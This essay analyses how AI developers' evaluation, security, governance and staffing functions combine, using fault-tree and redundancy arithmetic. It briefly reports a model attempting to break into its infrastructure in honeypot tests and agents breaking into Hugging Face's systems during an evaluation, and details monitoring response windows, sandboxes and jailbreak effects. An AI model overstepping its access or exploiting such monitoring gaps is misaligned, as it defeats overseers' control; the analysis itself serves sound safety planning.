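# How AI developers' safety functions combine, and whether redundancy offsets a weak one

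## The four safety functions and how they depend on one another

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. These models could contribute to severe harm in two main ways: someone might misuse one, say to make a biological weapon or break into a hospital network, or a model might take damaging actions that nobody asked for. Each company therefore runs a safety programme, which consists of all its ongoing safety work and the rules that coordinate it. The programme divides roughly into four safety functions: evaluation, security, governance and staffing. None of them prevents much harm alone, so it matters how a weakness in one affects the others.

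### What each function does

Evaluation means finding out what a model can do and how it tends to behave. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's evaluators gave Astra, then unreleased, 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They measured how often it could turn the flaws into working attacks. During the test, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model also found and used two "zero-days", flaws the software's maintainers did not yet know about.

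Security at an AI company protects model weights from theft and keeps models being tested from reaching computers they shouldn't access. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Controlling access to them is a typical security task. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described giving staff only temporary access, and only after a check on a hardware device, a stated reason and a colleague's approval.

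Governance determines who makes decisions, what evidence they use, and who can block a decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads the test results for each major new model and recommends what to do next. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Staffing means having enough people with the right skills to do all of these jobs when they need doing. For example, the possible security measures in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) include a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response. A developer that adopts these measures has to hire people for both and staff incident response overnight.

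The functions choose, build, test and maintain safeguards. A safeguard is one specific measure that prevents, detects or limits harm, such as a classifier that blocks requests for weapon designs, a network barrier, or a monitor that tracks what a model is doing. The fourfold division is a simplification. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead sorts the company's plans under security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and the people who build misuse classifiers fit only loosely under "security".

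### What the published frameworks have in common

Developers describe how the functions connect in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to safeguards and decisions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies around the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, and METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

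METR found nine recurring elements in twelve companies' safety policies. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Capability thresholds, evaluation schedules, and conditions for calling off a deployment each appear in nine policies, and conditions for halting development appear in eight. Only seven state an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their capabilities. This gap matters because the thresholds and halting conditions both depend on test results. Staffing is not among the nine elements.

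METR recorded whether an element was present, which is a low bar. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, set a higher one and graded twelve companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic came top with 34%, and the median was 18%. (They graded commitments on paper. A company may do more than it promises, or less.)

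The three leading developers have since moved in different directions. Google's April 2026 version kept the framework's structure and added a lower tier of thresholds for significant but less than severe harm. OpenAI applied version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, to Astra. In May 2026 it added a companion document for Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). By August it had begun rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

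Anthropic has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following the recommendations if its competitors do not. The recommendations call for a strong argument that a model is safe, instead of the old policy's fixed levels of protection.

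### One model through the chain

An "if-then" rule underlies these differences. If a model reaches a given level of danger, its protection must meet a corresponding standard. Astra illustrates the rule because OpenAI published its reasoning at several points between August 7, 2026, and the model's release on September 3.

The chain starts with a capability test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to write working attacks from known flaws. OpenAI built the newer V8 test because it worried that the model might have seen ExploitBench's answers in training. In sessions led by human experts, Astra also combined previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser to run commands on the underlying computer. Under its framework, OpenAI tests a version of a model that almost never refuses and gives it the best tools available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since users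 may later find ways to get more capability out of the model.

If the test misses the capability anyway, none of the later steps looks wrong. The security engineers meet the standard for a less dangerous model, the committee reads an accurate report of a bad test, and the release follows the policy. The policy contains a stricter requirement, but nothing triggers it. A late test causes the same problem until the result comes in. Anthropic acknowledged small lapses of both kinds in 2024. One round of evaluations finished three days after its deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. The company judged the risk minimal, which was probably right for the models of that year.

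Next, someone has to compare the results with a threshold. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a high-level goal. No benchmark score corresponds directly to that threshold, so the people responsible for governance have to judge from the evaluators' evidence whether a model meets it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had met the threshold. OpenAI did not say that Astra had met it until September 1. If the company had waited for confirmation before tightening security, development might have continued under weaker rules for more than three weeks.

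Google builds similar caution into its procedure with "alert thresholds", which should trip before a model reaches the critical level. Anthropic has found it difficult to show that a threshold is still some way off. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but it conceded that confidently ruling this out was getting harder, and it relied on more subjective assessment than it would like.

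Once a model reaches a capability threshold, its security and other safeguards have to meet the standard for that threshold. Google recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. The level is "2+" for models that add to the expected harm from biological or cyber attacks at severe scale, 3 for models that have substantially sped up AI development, and 4 for models that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost. OpenAI requires strong security during development and misuse safeguards before release for models rated High. For models rated Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and further development must stop until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

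For Astra, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, tighter network access and better protection of the weights, and paused only the work that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that a significant number of workloads were still paused. So when evaluators call for stricter security and the engineers are not ready, governance has to decide whether the work waits or continues without adequate protection.

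A security failure can also undo the other safety functions. Google points out that anyone who obtains or alters a model's weights may be able to remove all its safeguards. OpenAI says that a model that could evade sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitors could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate all other risks. Evaluation also depends on security, because testers need a sealed environment in which to run dangerous tests. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents working on a cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

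To decide whether to proceed, OpenAI then compiles a Safeguards Report, which sets out how harm could occur, the measures against each possibility, how well those measures performed, and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient. For Astra, the evidence included "honeypot" tests, in which a model faces very hard or impossible tasks and can try to break into the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the release.

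Stop authority is the recognised right and practical ability to halt a training run, an evaluation or a release. Without clear stop authority, evaluators can report a bad result accurately and on time and still not stop a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and then inform the board. Google refers to "the appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found that it is often unclear who holds the final decision or a veto, and that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" even for steps as large as pausing development.

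After that, the company monitors the model in use. OpenAI's internal monitoring starts with detectors that need little computing power. They check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes. If a serious security boundary seems to be at stake, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under those targets, a real problem could continue for about an hour, or longer if the people on call are too few or too junior to make the decision. Google's staff may also revise a risk assessment, the first step in the chain, based on what monitoring finds.

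### Who depends on whom

The dependencies therefore run in several directions.

| Function | What it needs from the others | What happens if that is late, mistaken or ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A sealed test environment (security); time before release (governance); specialists in fields such as biology and hacking (staffing) | Tests spill into real systems, or miss a capability |
| Security | A correct estimate of the model's danger (evaluation); backing to hold up work (governance); engineers on call (staffing) | Protection suits a weaker model than the one in the building |
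| Governance | Sound test results (evaluation); evidence that protections hold (evaluation and security); people able to question both (staffing) | Leaders approve a release on false grounds |
| Staffing | Budget and priority (governance); early notice of new dangers (evaluation) | Testers rush, and alarms go unanswered |

Staffing gets the least attention in the frameworks, but Anthropic assigns it to the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". Governance is therefore responsible for the staff who supply its evidence.

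### Weakest link or strong layers

In reliability engineering, series dependence means that every part must work for the system to prevent harm. The path from test to threshold to security requirement looks like an example. Redundancy means that more than one part can do the same protective job, so one can fail without harm. Defence in depth means placing several different safeguards between a hazard and the harm. In 2024, Anthropic planned four such layers against misuse: access controls, classifiers that filter requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

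The usual picture of this strategy is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of protection is a slice with holes in it, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. How often they line up depends on whether the layers are independent, meaning that one layer's failure does not make another's more likely. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail for one shared reason, as when two monitors were trained on the same faulty data. A compensating control is a measure that a company accepts in place of a missing required one because it serves the same purpose. Anthropic used the term in 2024 for its vetting of partners whose work required an adjustment to the standard safeguards.

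The weakest-link claim is that a safety programme is no safer than its weakest function. The argument is that the functions work in series, so a failure in one can undermine the others. Excellent security does little for a model whose dangers nobody measured, and measuring them does little if leaders release the model regardless. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to the whole industry. It fears that if careful companies paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

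The rival view is that strong layers make up for weak ones. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, and OpenAI released it with classifiers and account-level checks as further safeguards. The same reasoning might extend from safeguards to functions. If a developer with mediocre tests applied strict security to every frontier model whatever the results, a missed capability could matter much less. OpenAI moved some way in this direction in August 2026, when it went from focusing its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest to requiring it for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's capability use tools. Monitoring this broadly takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored workloads use, and it compensates for weak tests only to the extent that the monitors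 can catch what the testers missed.

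## When the weakest function limits the whole: the arithmetic

The weakest-link claim and the competing claim describe different arrangements of parts, and reliability engineers have a formula for each. These formulas make it fairly easy to see when a backup makes up for a weak function and when it is mostly wasted money.

### Series and parallel

Suppose a safety programme has n parts, part i does its job with probability pᵢ, and the parts fail independently. The chance that a series works is then

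R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

No factor is greater than 1, so R can never exceed the smallest of them. This proves the weakest-link claim for any series. A series is even less reliable than its weakest part when the other parts can also fail. For example, four functions that each work 90% of the time, none of which looks weak alone, make a chain that works only 66% of the time.

In a parallel arrangement, any one working part is enough. The whole fails only if every part fails, so the failure rates multiply instead:

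1 − R = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Now the whole is at least as reliable as its best part. Hillier (2021) gives the example of a car that can stop if either its front or its rear brakes work. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more dramatic one. If safety depends on a single technique that fails 1% of the time, the chance of failure is 1%. With ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, it is one in ten billion, provided they fail independently. (If they always fail together, it is still 10%.)

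Both arrangements are special cases of a "k out of n" system, which works if at least k of its n parts do. A series system needs all n parts to work, and a parallel system needs only one. In safety programmes, managers often choose k. Two evaluation teams are in parallel if either team's alarm can hold up a release. If leaders act only when both teams raise the alarm, the same teams running the same tests are in series.

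### Minimal cut sets

Most real systems mix the two arrangements, and engineers use a fault tree to work out which applies where. They start from the harm and work backwards, one immediate cause at a time, until they reach basic failures they don't need to break down further. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) explain the method in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA.

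The most useful output of a fault tree is its list of minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a set of basic failures that together are enough to let the harm through, but would not be if any one of them were removed. A set with only one member is a single point of failure. Every part of a pure series system is a single point of failure, while a pure parallel system has only one minimal cut set, which contains the failure of every part.

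Multiplying the failure rates within each set and adding up the results gives an estimate of the chance of harm. This shortcut assumes that failures are independent and counts the overlaps between sets twice, so the handbook recommends it only when the probabilities are below about 0.1.

### One chain, worked through

Take a new model that does have a dangerous capability. Evaluators catch it with probability 0.6. If they do, governance acts on the finding with probability 0.95, and the safeguards it orders hold with probability 0.95. The numbers are only illustrative. The chain succeeds with probability

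0.6 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.54

There are three minimal cut sets, each with one member: a missed capability, a failed decision and a failed safeguard. Adding their probabilities gives a 50% chance of failure, but the true figure is 46%. Adding is a good approximation only when all the probabilities are small, and one of these is 0.4.

Suppose the developer can make one addition. One option is a second safeguard that works 90% of the time and can do the whole job alone. Both safeguards then fail together only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of the time, down from 5% with the first alone, but the success rate of the whole chain rises only from 54% to 57%. Even a perfect safeguard would get it only to 57%, because in 40% of cases nobody knows that the safeguard is necessary.

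Or the developer could pay for a second, independent evaluation team that is no better than the first. Both teams miss the capability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so evaluation now works 84% of the time and the whole chain works 76% of the time. The new team is much less reliable than the new safeguard would have been, but it helps more than eight times as much because redundancy helps most where it duplicates the weak function.

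The advantage of adding teams ends after the third, which brings the chain to 84%. From there, the second safeguard would add slightly more than a fourth team.

All of this assumes that an alarm from either team is enough for leaders to act. If they wait for both teams to agree, evaluation works only 36% of the time and the chain drops to 32%, well below where it started. But acting on either team's alarm also means more false alarms. If each team wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, the two together flag 19%, and leaders who hear that many false alarms may act on fewer than 95% of the real ones.

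The other big assumption is independence. It matters less for the steps in series, where each rate is already conditional on the earlier steps (governance acts 95% of the time *once it has a finding*). The backup's value depends on how often the second team catches what the first one missed, and two teams with similar habits may miss the same things. *SAGE* (2026) proves for layered safeguards in general that extra layers cannot push the joint miss rate below the share of cases in which one common cause defeats them all. In this example, however, the second team has to catch only about 7% of the first team's misses to do as much good as the second safeguard.

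### Three routes to harm

A developer has more than one fault tree, because the same functions combine differently depending on how the harm comes about. OpenAI's Safeguards Report, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, also considers each route to harm separately. That seems right, because a function can be a single point of failure on one route and irrelevant on another.

The worked example best fits misuse of a released model. Evaluation, the release decision and the safeguards as a group are in series. Within the group, the model's refusals, the classifiers and the account checks can back each other up, since a harmful request has to get past all of them. Evaluation also has a late and undesirable backup, because outsiders may discover a capability it missed after the model is released, and the developer can then tighten the safeguards.

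A misuser may also face a series of steps that must all succeed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) models a scientific process this way, with N steps. With an unrestricted model, the misuser succeeds at each step 95% of the time. With classifiers in place, the misuser gets equally detailed help at 60% of steps, but at the other 40% gets half the detail and succeeds only 50% of the time. The average success rate per step is then 77%. Over 50 steps, this imperfect safeguard cuts the chance of finishing from about 8% to about two in a million.

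The paper presents this calculation as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on its assumptions. It treats each step as an independent attempt to get round the classifiers. A misuser who finds one trick that works at every step doesn't face 50 separate obstacles, and if failed steps can be retried, a single failure doesn't end the attempt.

Two safeguards are in parallel only against an attack that both can stop. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, simulated attacks on an insurer's AI assistant. Four layers of protection cut the success rate of direct prompt injection, in which a user types in malicious instructions, from 40% to 6%. Only one layer helped against each of the other two attacks. Quarantining retrieved text helped against instructions planted in documents that the assistant reads, and access control stopped users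 from retrieving documents they had no right to see.

Misuse safeguards can't be relied on if the model's weights are stolen, since the thief may be able to remove them. Protection against theft therefore depends on security, which has elements both in series and in parallel. The possible ways in are in series for the defender, because a thief needs only one. Along any one way in, barriers such as a hardware check, a colleague's approval and a limit on how much data can leave are in parallel, because the thief has to get past all of them. An intrusion alarm counts as a backup only if someone can act on it before the copying finishes.

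Evaluation matters on this route if the developer tightens security only when a model crosses a threshold. If the crossing is missed, the weights still have ordinary security. Suppose ordinary security defeats half of serious attempts and strict security defeats 90%. With the same evaluators and leaders as before, strict security is in place 57% of the time, and the developer defeats 73% of attempts overall. Adding a second evaluation team raises that to 82%. Improving ordinary security instead, so that it defeats 80% of attempts, raises it to 86%. If every frontier model gets strict security regardless of its test results, the figure is 90% and no longer depends on evaluation, but some models get more protection than they need.

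The release decision can't prevent a model in internal use from taking an unauthorised action, because the model acts before anyone decides whether to release it. The remaining safeguards are the sandbox and, if that fails, monitoring. For monitoring to work, a detector has to flag the action and somebody then has to stop it in time. This requires people on call who have the authority to stop the work, so staffing and governance are each a single point of failure for monitoring. If either fails, a working sandbox would still block the action.

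Harm therefore requires the sandbox to fail and either the detector or the response to fail as well, so the minimal cut sets are {sandbox, detector} and {sandbox, response}. Suppose the sandbox fails to stop 10% of the harmful actions a model attempts, the detector misses 20% of those, and the response comes too late for 30% of the ones the detector catches. The monitoring branch then fails for 44% of the actions that get past the sandbox, so 4.4% of all attempts cause harm.

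Response is the weakest part, but halving its failure rate lowers the total only to 3.2%, while halving the sandbox's failure rate lowers it to 2.2%. The sandbox has the larger effect, even though it is already the most reliable of the three, because it belongs to both cut sets. Fixing the weakest part, which is good advice for a series, can therefore be bad advice when parts back each other up.

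Evaluation comes earlier on this route. If tests show that a model tends to break out of its environment, the developer can withhold access or restrict the work it gives the model. But developers run models in training and testing before all the results are in, so evaluation can't be the only safeguard. Later safeguards can't fully make up for earlier problems either. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an attacker poisoning the information an AI agent takes in, an attack that guardrails on the agent's actions can't completely neutralise.

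The routes are in series, because a programme that blocks two of them and leaves the third open has not prevented the harm. An attacker who can choose will take the open one. The economics paper *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) analyses contests in which the defending group is only as strong as its weakest member and the attacking group is as strong as its best. A strong average across routes does little to protect a defender in that position.

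### Minimum, product or sum

People who call a safety programme "only as strong as its weakest link" could mean that its safety equals the minimum of its parts, or that it equals the product of its parts, so that the weakest part lowers it most. Others talk as if safety were a sum, so that strength in one part makes up for weakness in another. The best use of the next unit of effort depends on which of these three rules applies.

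The minimum rule comes from *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983), a paper on public goods, which benefit a whole community whoever provides them. Economists had usually added up everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer pointed out that sometimes only the smallest contribution counts, as when each person looks after one link of a chain, and sometimes only the largest. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) illustrates these cases with a city's defences. The city's safety depends on the lowest stretch of the wall if attackers come over there, on the highest wall if there are several, one inside another, and on the total work everyone puts in if that determines the wall's strength.

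For probabilities, the minimum rule is exact when every threat that beats a strong part would also beat the weak one. This is roughly true of one thief of a given skill who tries each way in, but not of unrelated mistakes by different teams.

Multiplication is the better model when mistakes are unrelated. Its best-known use in economics is Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the part whose malfunction in the cold destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Kremer considers a firm whose product depends on n tasks. A worker's skill, q, is the average share of the product's full value that remains after that worker does the task. Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent, so expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

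Kremer also assumes that a firm cannot replace one good worker with two mediocre ones, which would rule out the second evaluation team. Whether that is realistic depends on the job. Two mediocre security architects probably don't design one excellent network, but when two teams look for a dangerous capability, only one of them needs to find it. I'd guess that redundancy is easier to get from people who search than from people who design or decide.

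Here is what each rule gives for the worked example, with an average standing in for the sum so that the figures are comparable.

| The chain | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 60% | 54% | 83% |
| With a second safeguard | 60% | 57% | 85% |
| With a second evaluation team | 84% | 76% | 91% |

Under the minimum rule, all new effort should go to evaluation until it reaches 95%, the level of the other two functions. Up to that point, each percentage point gained in evaluation raises the overall figure by one point, and improving the other functions adds nothing. Beyond 95%, the overall figure rises only if all three improve.

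Under the product rule, a one-point gain in one part raises the overall score by the product of the other parts. A point of evaluation adds 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 points overall, and a point of governance or safeguards adds 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Evaluation is still the most valuable part to improve, but improving the others also helps, and cost can reverse the order. If a point of evaluation costs more than about 1.6 times as much as a point of governance, the money should go to governance. This is plausible, since a function may be weak precisely because it is hard to improve.

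Under the product rule, improving one function also helps more when the others work well. If governance and safeguards each worked only half the time, a one-point improvement in evaluation would raise the total by only 0.25 points. Kremer uses this property to explain why firms with skilled workers in most jobs will pay the most for a skilled worker in the last one. For AI developers, it means that better tests do the most good at a company that will act on the results.

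Under the sum rule, a one-point improvement adds the same amount to the total wherever it is made, so the next unit of work should go wherever a point takes the least effort to gain. That can be sensible within a function, for instance when two teams share out hours of adversarial testing. It is a mistake to apply the rule between functions in series, which is what averaging their scores does.

### Effort and free riding

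The success rates so far have been fixed numbers, but in practice they depend on how hard people try, which depends partly on what they expect from everyone else. Varian models this with two agents. Each chooses an effort x at a cost of c per unit and gains v if the system works. The chance that it works depends on the sum, the minimum or the maximum of their efforts.

When the sum or the maximum counts, the agent with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other free rides. When the minimum counts, nobody gains by doing more than the least motivated agent, so that agent sets the level for both. (Lower levels are possible too, if each expects little of the other.)

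Suppose a system works with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is either the sum of two agents' efforts or the lower of the two. Each unit of effort lowers the payoff of the agent who makes it by 1. One agent gains 10 if the system works and the other gains 2. If efforts add up, the agent with more to gain works until the system is 90% reliable. If the minimum counts, the agent with less to gain stops at 50%, and the other has no reason to do more. The reliability that maximizes their combined payoff is 92% in the first case and 83% in the second, so in this example individual incentives leave a small shortfall when efforts add up and a large one when the weakest effort decides.

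This seems to contradict Hirshleifer, who found that contributions fall short of the ideal by less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and by more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed that pattern in experiments. The results differ because of how similar the agents are. Someone who looks after one link of a chain can't leave the job to others, which discourages free riding. Varian's weakest-link case has no shortfall when the agents are identical, but one appears when an agent cares much less than the others or finds the work much more expensive.

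Safety functions are rarely alike in this way. A security team may suffer badly from a breach, while a product executive suffers mostly from delay. Varian's remedy also depends on how efforts combine. When they add up, it is enough to charge failures to the agent who can reduce them most cheaply. When the lowest effort determines the outcome, Varian recommends a standard of due care for each agent, with liability for anyone who falls below it. For a developer, this supports setting a minimum standard for every function in a series rather than relying on one accountable owner.

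When two checkers back each other up, each may relax because the other is there. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that this free riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable than one with less.

### What the model leaves out

The formulas treat each part as either working or failed, but many failures are partial. "This safeguard works 95% of the time" could mean that it has a 95% chance of stopping every attempt, or that it stops 95 attempts in every 100. Kremer can treat the two alike because the firms in the model care only about average output. For severe harm, the difference matters. A misuser with 100 independent tries has a 5% chance of getting through the first kind of safeguard and a more than 99% chance of getting through the second.

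Safeguards can also weaken over time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates what happens when someone publishes a working jailbreak while other users are partway through a misuse attempt. The assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards, and each user's chance of success grows from the level it had already reached. In the simulation, the jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt misuse, which looks optimistic because news of a jailbreak would probably attract more attempts.

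Feedback is harder to include. Evaluators need time and money from leaders, who decide how much to give partly based on what evaluators find. An underfunded team finds less, which makes the risk look smaller and the next budget harder to defend. A standard fault tree can't represent this feedback, because a failure in evaluation would be among its own causes. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to cut such loops. When one system depends on another, the tree counts only the failures that begin inside the other system. This keeps the logic sound but leaves out how feedback can make a small weakness grow.

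The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Nobody knows how often evaluators miss a dangerous capability, because a capability that everyone missed doesn't appear in the records. For theft, the rate isn't constant. In Varian's model of attack and defence, an attacker whose costs are high relative to the prize gives up, while one with a better cost-to-prize ratio than the defender forces the defender to make the maximum effort. The NASA handbook advises analysts not to model people taking unforeseen wrong actions, because the possible actions are endless. Unauthorised behaviour by an AI model is hard to model for much the same reason.

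The handbook calls probabilities of one in a billion or lower "fictitious" and says they generally show that the analyst has missed more likely ways to fail. Dung and Mai's figure of one in ten billion is lower still, which supports their own warning about relying on independence. High estimates of failure can also cause problems. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave astronauts such a low chance of reaching the Moon and returning that NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the *Challenger* accident in 1986.

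Still, a developer can rank its options correctly even with inaccurate estimates. In the worked example, a second evaluation team as good as the first beats the second safeguard whenever evaluation catches less than about 95% of dangerous capabilities, provided the other rates stay the same and the teams are independent. The ranking is therefore the same whether evaluators catch 40% or 80%.

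## Why backups fail together

In the worked example, a second evaluation team cut the share of missed capabilities from 40% to 16%, provided the two teams failed independently. Usually, though, the second team is more likely to miss a capability if the first team missed it, and this effect is sometimes large enough to change whether a backup is worth having.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest reason backups fail together is a common cause. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate.

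Engineers first proposed the beta-factor model for nuclear power, to count failures that have a common cause. Beta (β) is the share of a part's failures that are of this kind. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from an engineering-software manual, defines them as failures whose cause makes every part in the group fail.

Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps and needs only one. Each pump fails to start 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 0.01% of the time. Now suppose β, the share of each pump's failures that come from a common cause, is 10%, perhaps because both pumps get their power from the same cable. A common cause then disables both pumps 0.1% of the time. Separate causes disable each pump 0.9% of the time, and these failures coincide about 0.008% of the time. In total, both pumps fail 0.108% of the time, almost eleven times as often as if their failures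 were independent.

A third pump on the same cable lowers the total chance of failure only from 0.108% to 0.100%. If the pumps failed independently, it would make failure a hundred times less likely.

The same β matters much less for the evaluation teams. If a tenth of each team's misses have a shared cause, 17.5% of dangerous capabilities get past both teams instead of 16%. Two parts that each fail 40% of the time often fail together by chance, so a few shared failures add little. Shared causes matter most when each part looks very reliable, which is also when multiplying the parts' failure rates gives the lowest estimates of joint failure.

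The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables either every part or none. Analysts of nuclear plants now mostly use more detailed models, in which a cause can disable some parts and spare others, and they estimate the share of failures of each kind from operating records. AI developers have few such records. The beta-factor model also doesn't explain why two parts that share no cable would fail together.

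### Hard cases are hard for everyone

Two checks can fail together even if nothing connects them, as long as some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for programs that people write independently to the same specification. The argument applies equally to evaluation teams.

Imagine all the teams that a developer might have hired. Let θ(x) be the share of them that would miss capability x, so that θ measures how hard x is to find. A team picked at random misses a capability with probability E[θ], the average difficulty. Now pick a second team without regard to the first. For any one capability the two picks are independent, so the chance that both teams miss it is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all capabilities gives

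P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step uses the definition of variance. The first term, (E[θ])², is the product of the two miss rates, which would be the chance that both miss if the misses were independent. The second term is the variance of difficulty, which can't be negative and is zero only if every capability that comes up is equally hard to find.

Suppose two teams each miss 40% of dangerous capabilities overall. Half of the capabilities are easy to find, and each team misses 10% of those. The other half are hard to find, and each team misses 70% of those. Together, the teams miss 1% of the easy capabilities and 49% of the hard ones, an average of 25%. The formula gives the same answer, with 0.16 from the product and 0.09 from the variance.

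The second team misses 62.5% of the capabilities the first team missed, rather than the 40% it would miss in a fair sample, because seven out of eight of the first team's misses are hard. This can happen even if the teams share no staff, tools or opinions. Eckhardt and Lee stress that "independent" describes only how the teams are chosen, which doesn't guarantee that they fail independently.

In the chain from the previous section, two such teams raise the overall success rate from 54% to 68%, compared with 76% for two independent teams and 57% for a second safeguard. The correlation also makes it worthwhile to add more teams before adding the safeguard. After three independent teams, the safeguard would add more than a fourth team, but here the fourth team still adds more because the first three have left more for it to find.

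The result is worse if the teams vote. A group that decides by majority can do worse than a single member, a possibility Eckhardt and Lee examined in their study of computer programs. If leaders act only when at least two of three teams raise the alarm, they miss 2.8% of the easy capabilities but 78% of the hard ones, because most teams miss a hard capability and outvote the team that found it. The average is 40.6%, slightly worse than one team alone. If the teams' failures were independent, the same vote would cut misses to 35%.

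The beta-factor model is a special case of this one, in which a few cases defeat everybody and all the others are equally hard.

### Choosing checks that differ

The variance appears in full because both teams come from the same population and find the same things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and let different teams use deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function. If a(x) is the chance that a team using the first method misses x, and b(x) is the same for the second method, then

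P(both miss) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same cases. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative.

Suppose the second team's method reverses the pattern, missing 70% of the capabilities the first team finds easy and 10% of those the first team finds hard. Each team still misses 40% overall, but only 7% of each kind gets past both teams, less than half the 16% that independence would give. If the second method missed 40% of each kind, the covariance would be zero and the joint miss rate exactly 16%.

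The chance that a physical part fails often varies with its operating conditions, so identical parts fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, shows that for hardware too, forcing the designs to differ can in theory make parts fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

Real methods seldom complement each other so neatly, because some problems are hard with any method. Still, a developer can aim for a small covariance. Telling two teams not to talk to each other leaves the variance in place, but the covariance may be small if one team runs automated tests while the other has human experts work with the model, as OpenAI did for Astra's cyber capabilities.

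### Separately written programs

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of whether separate work produces independent failures. They studied N-version programming, in which several people each write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. Airbus was already using a two-program form of this in the A310's wing-flap controls.

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

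Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs (calculated from the paper's test statistic). In fact, this happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

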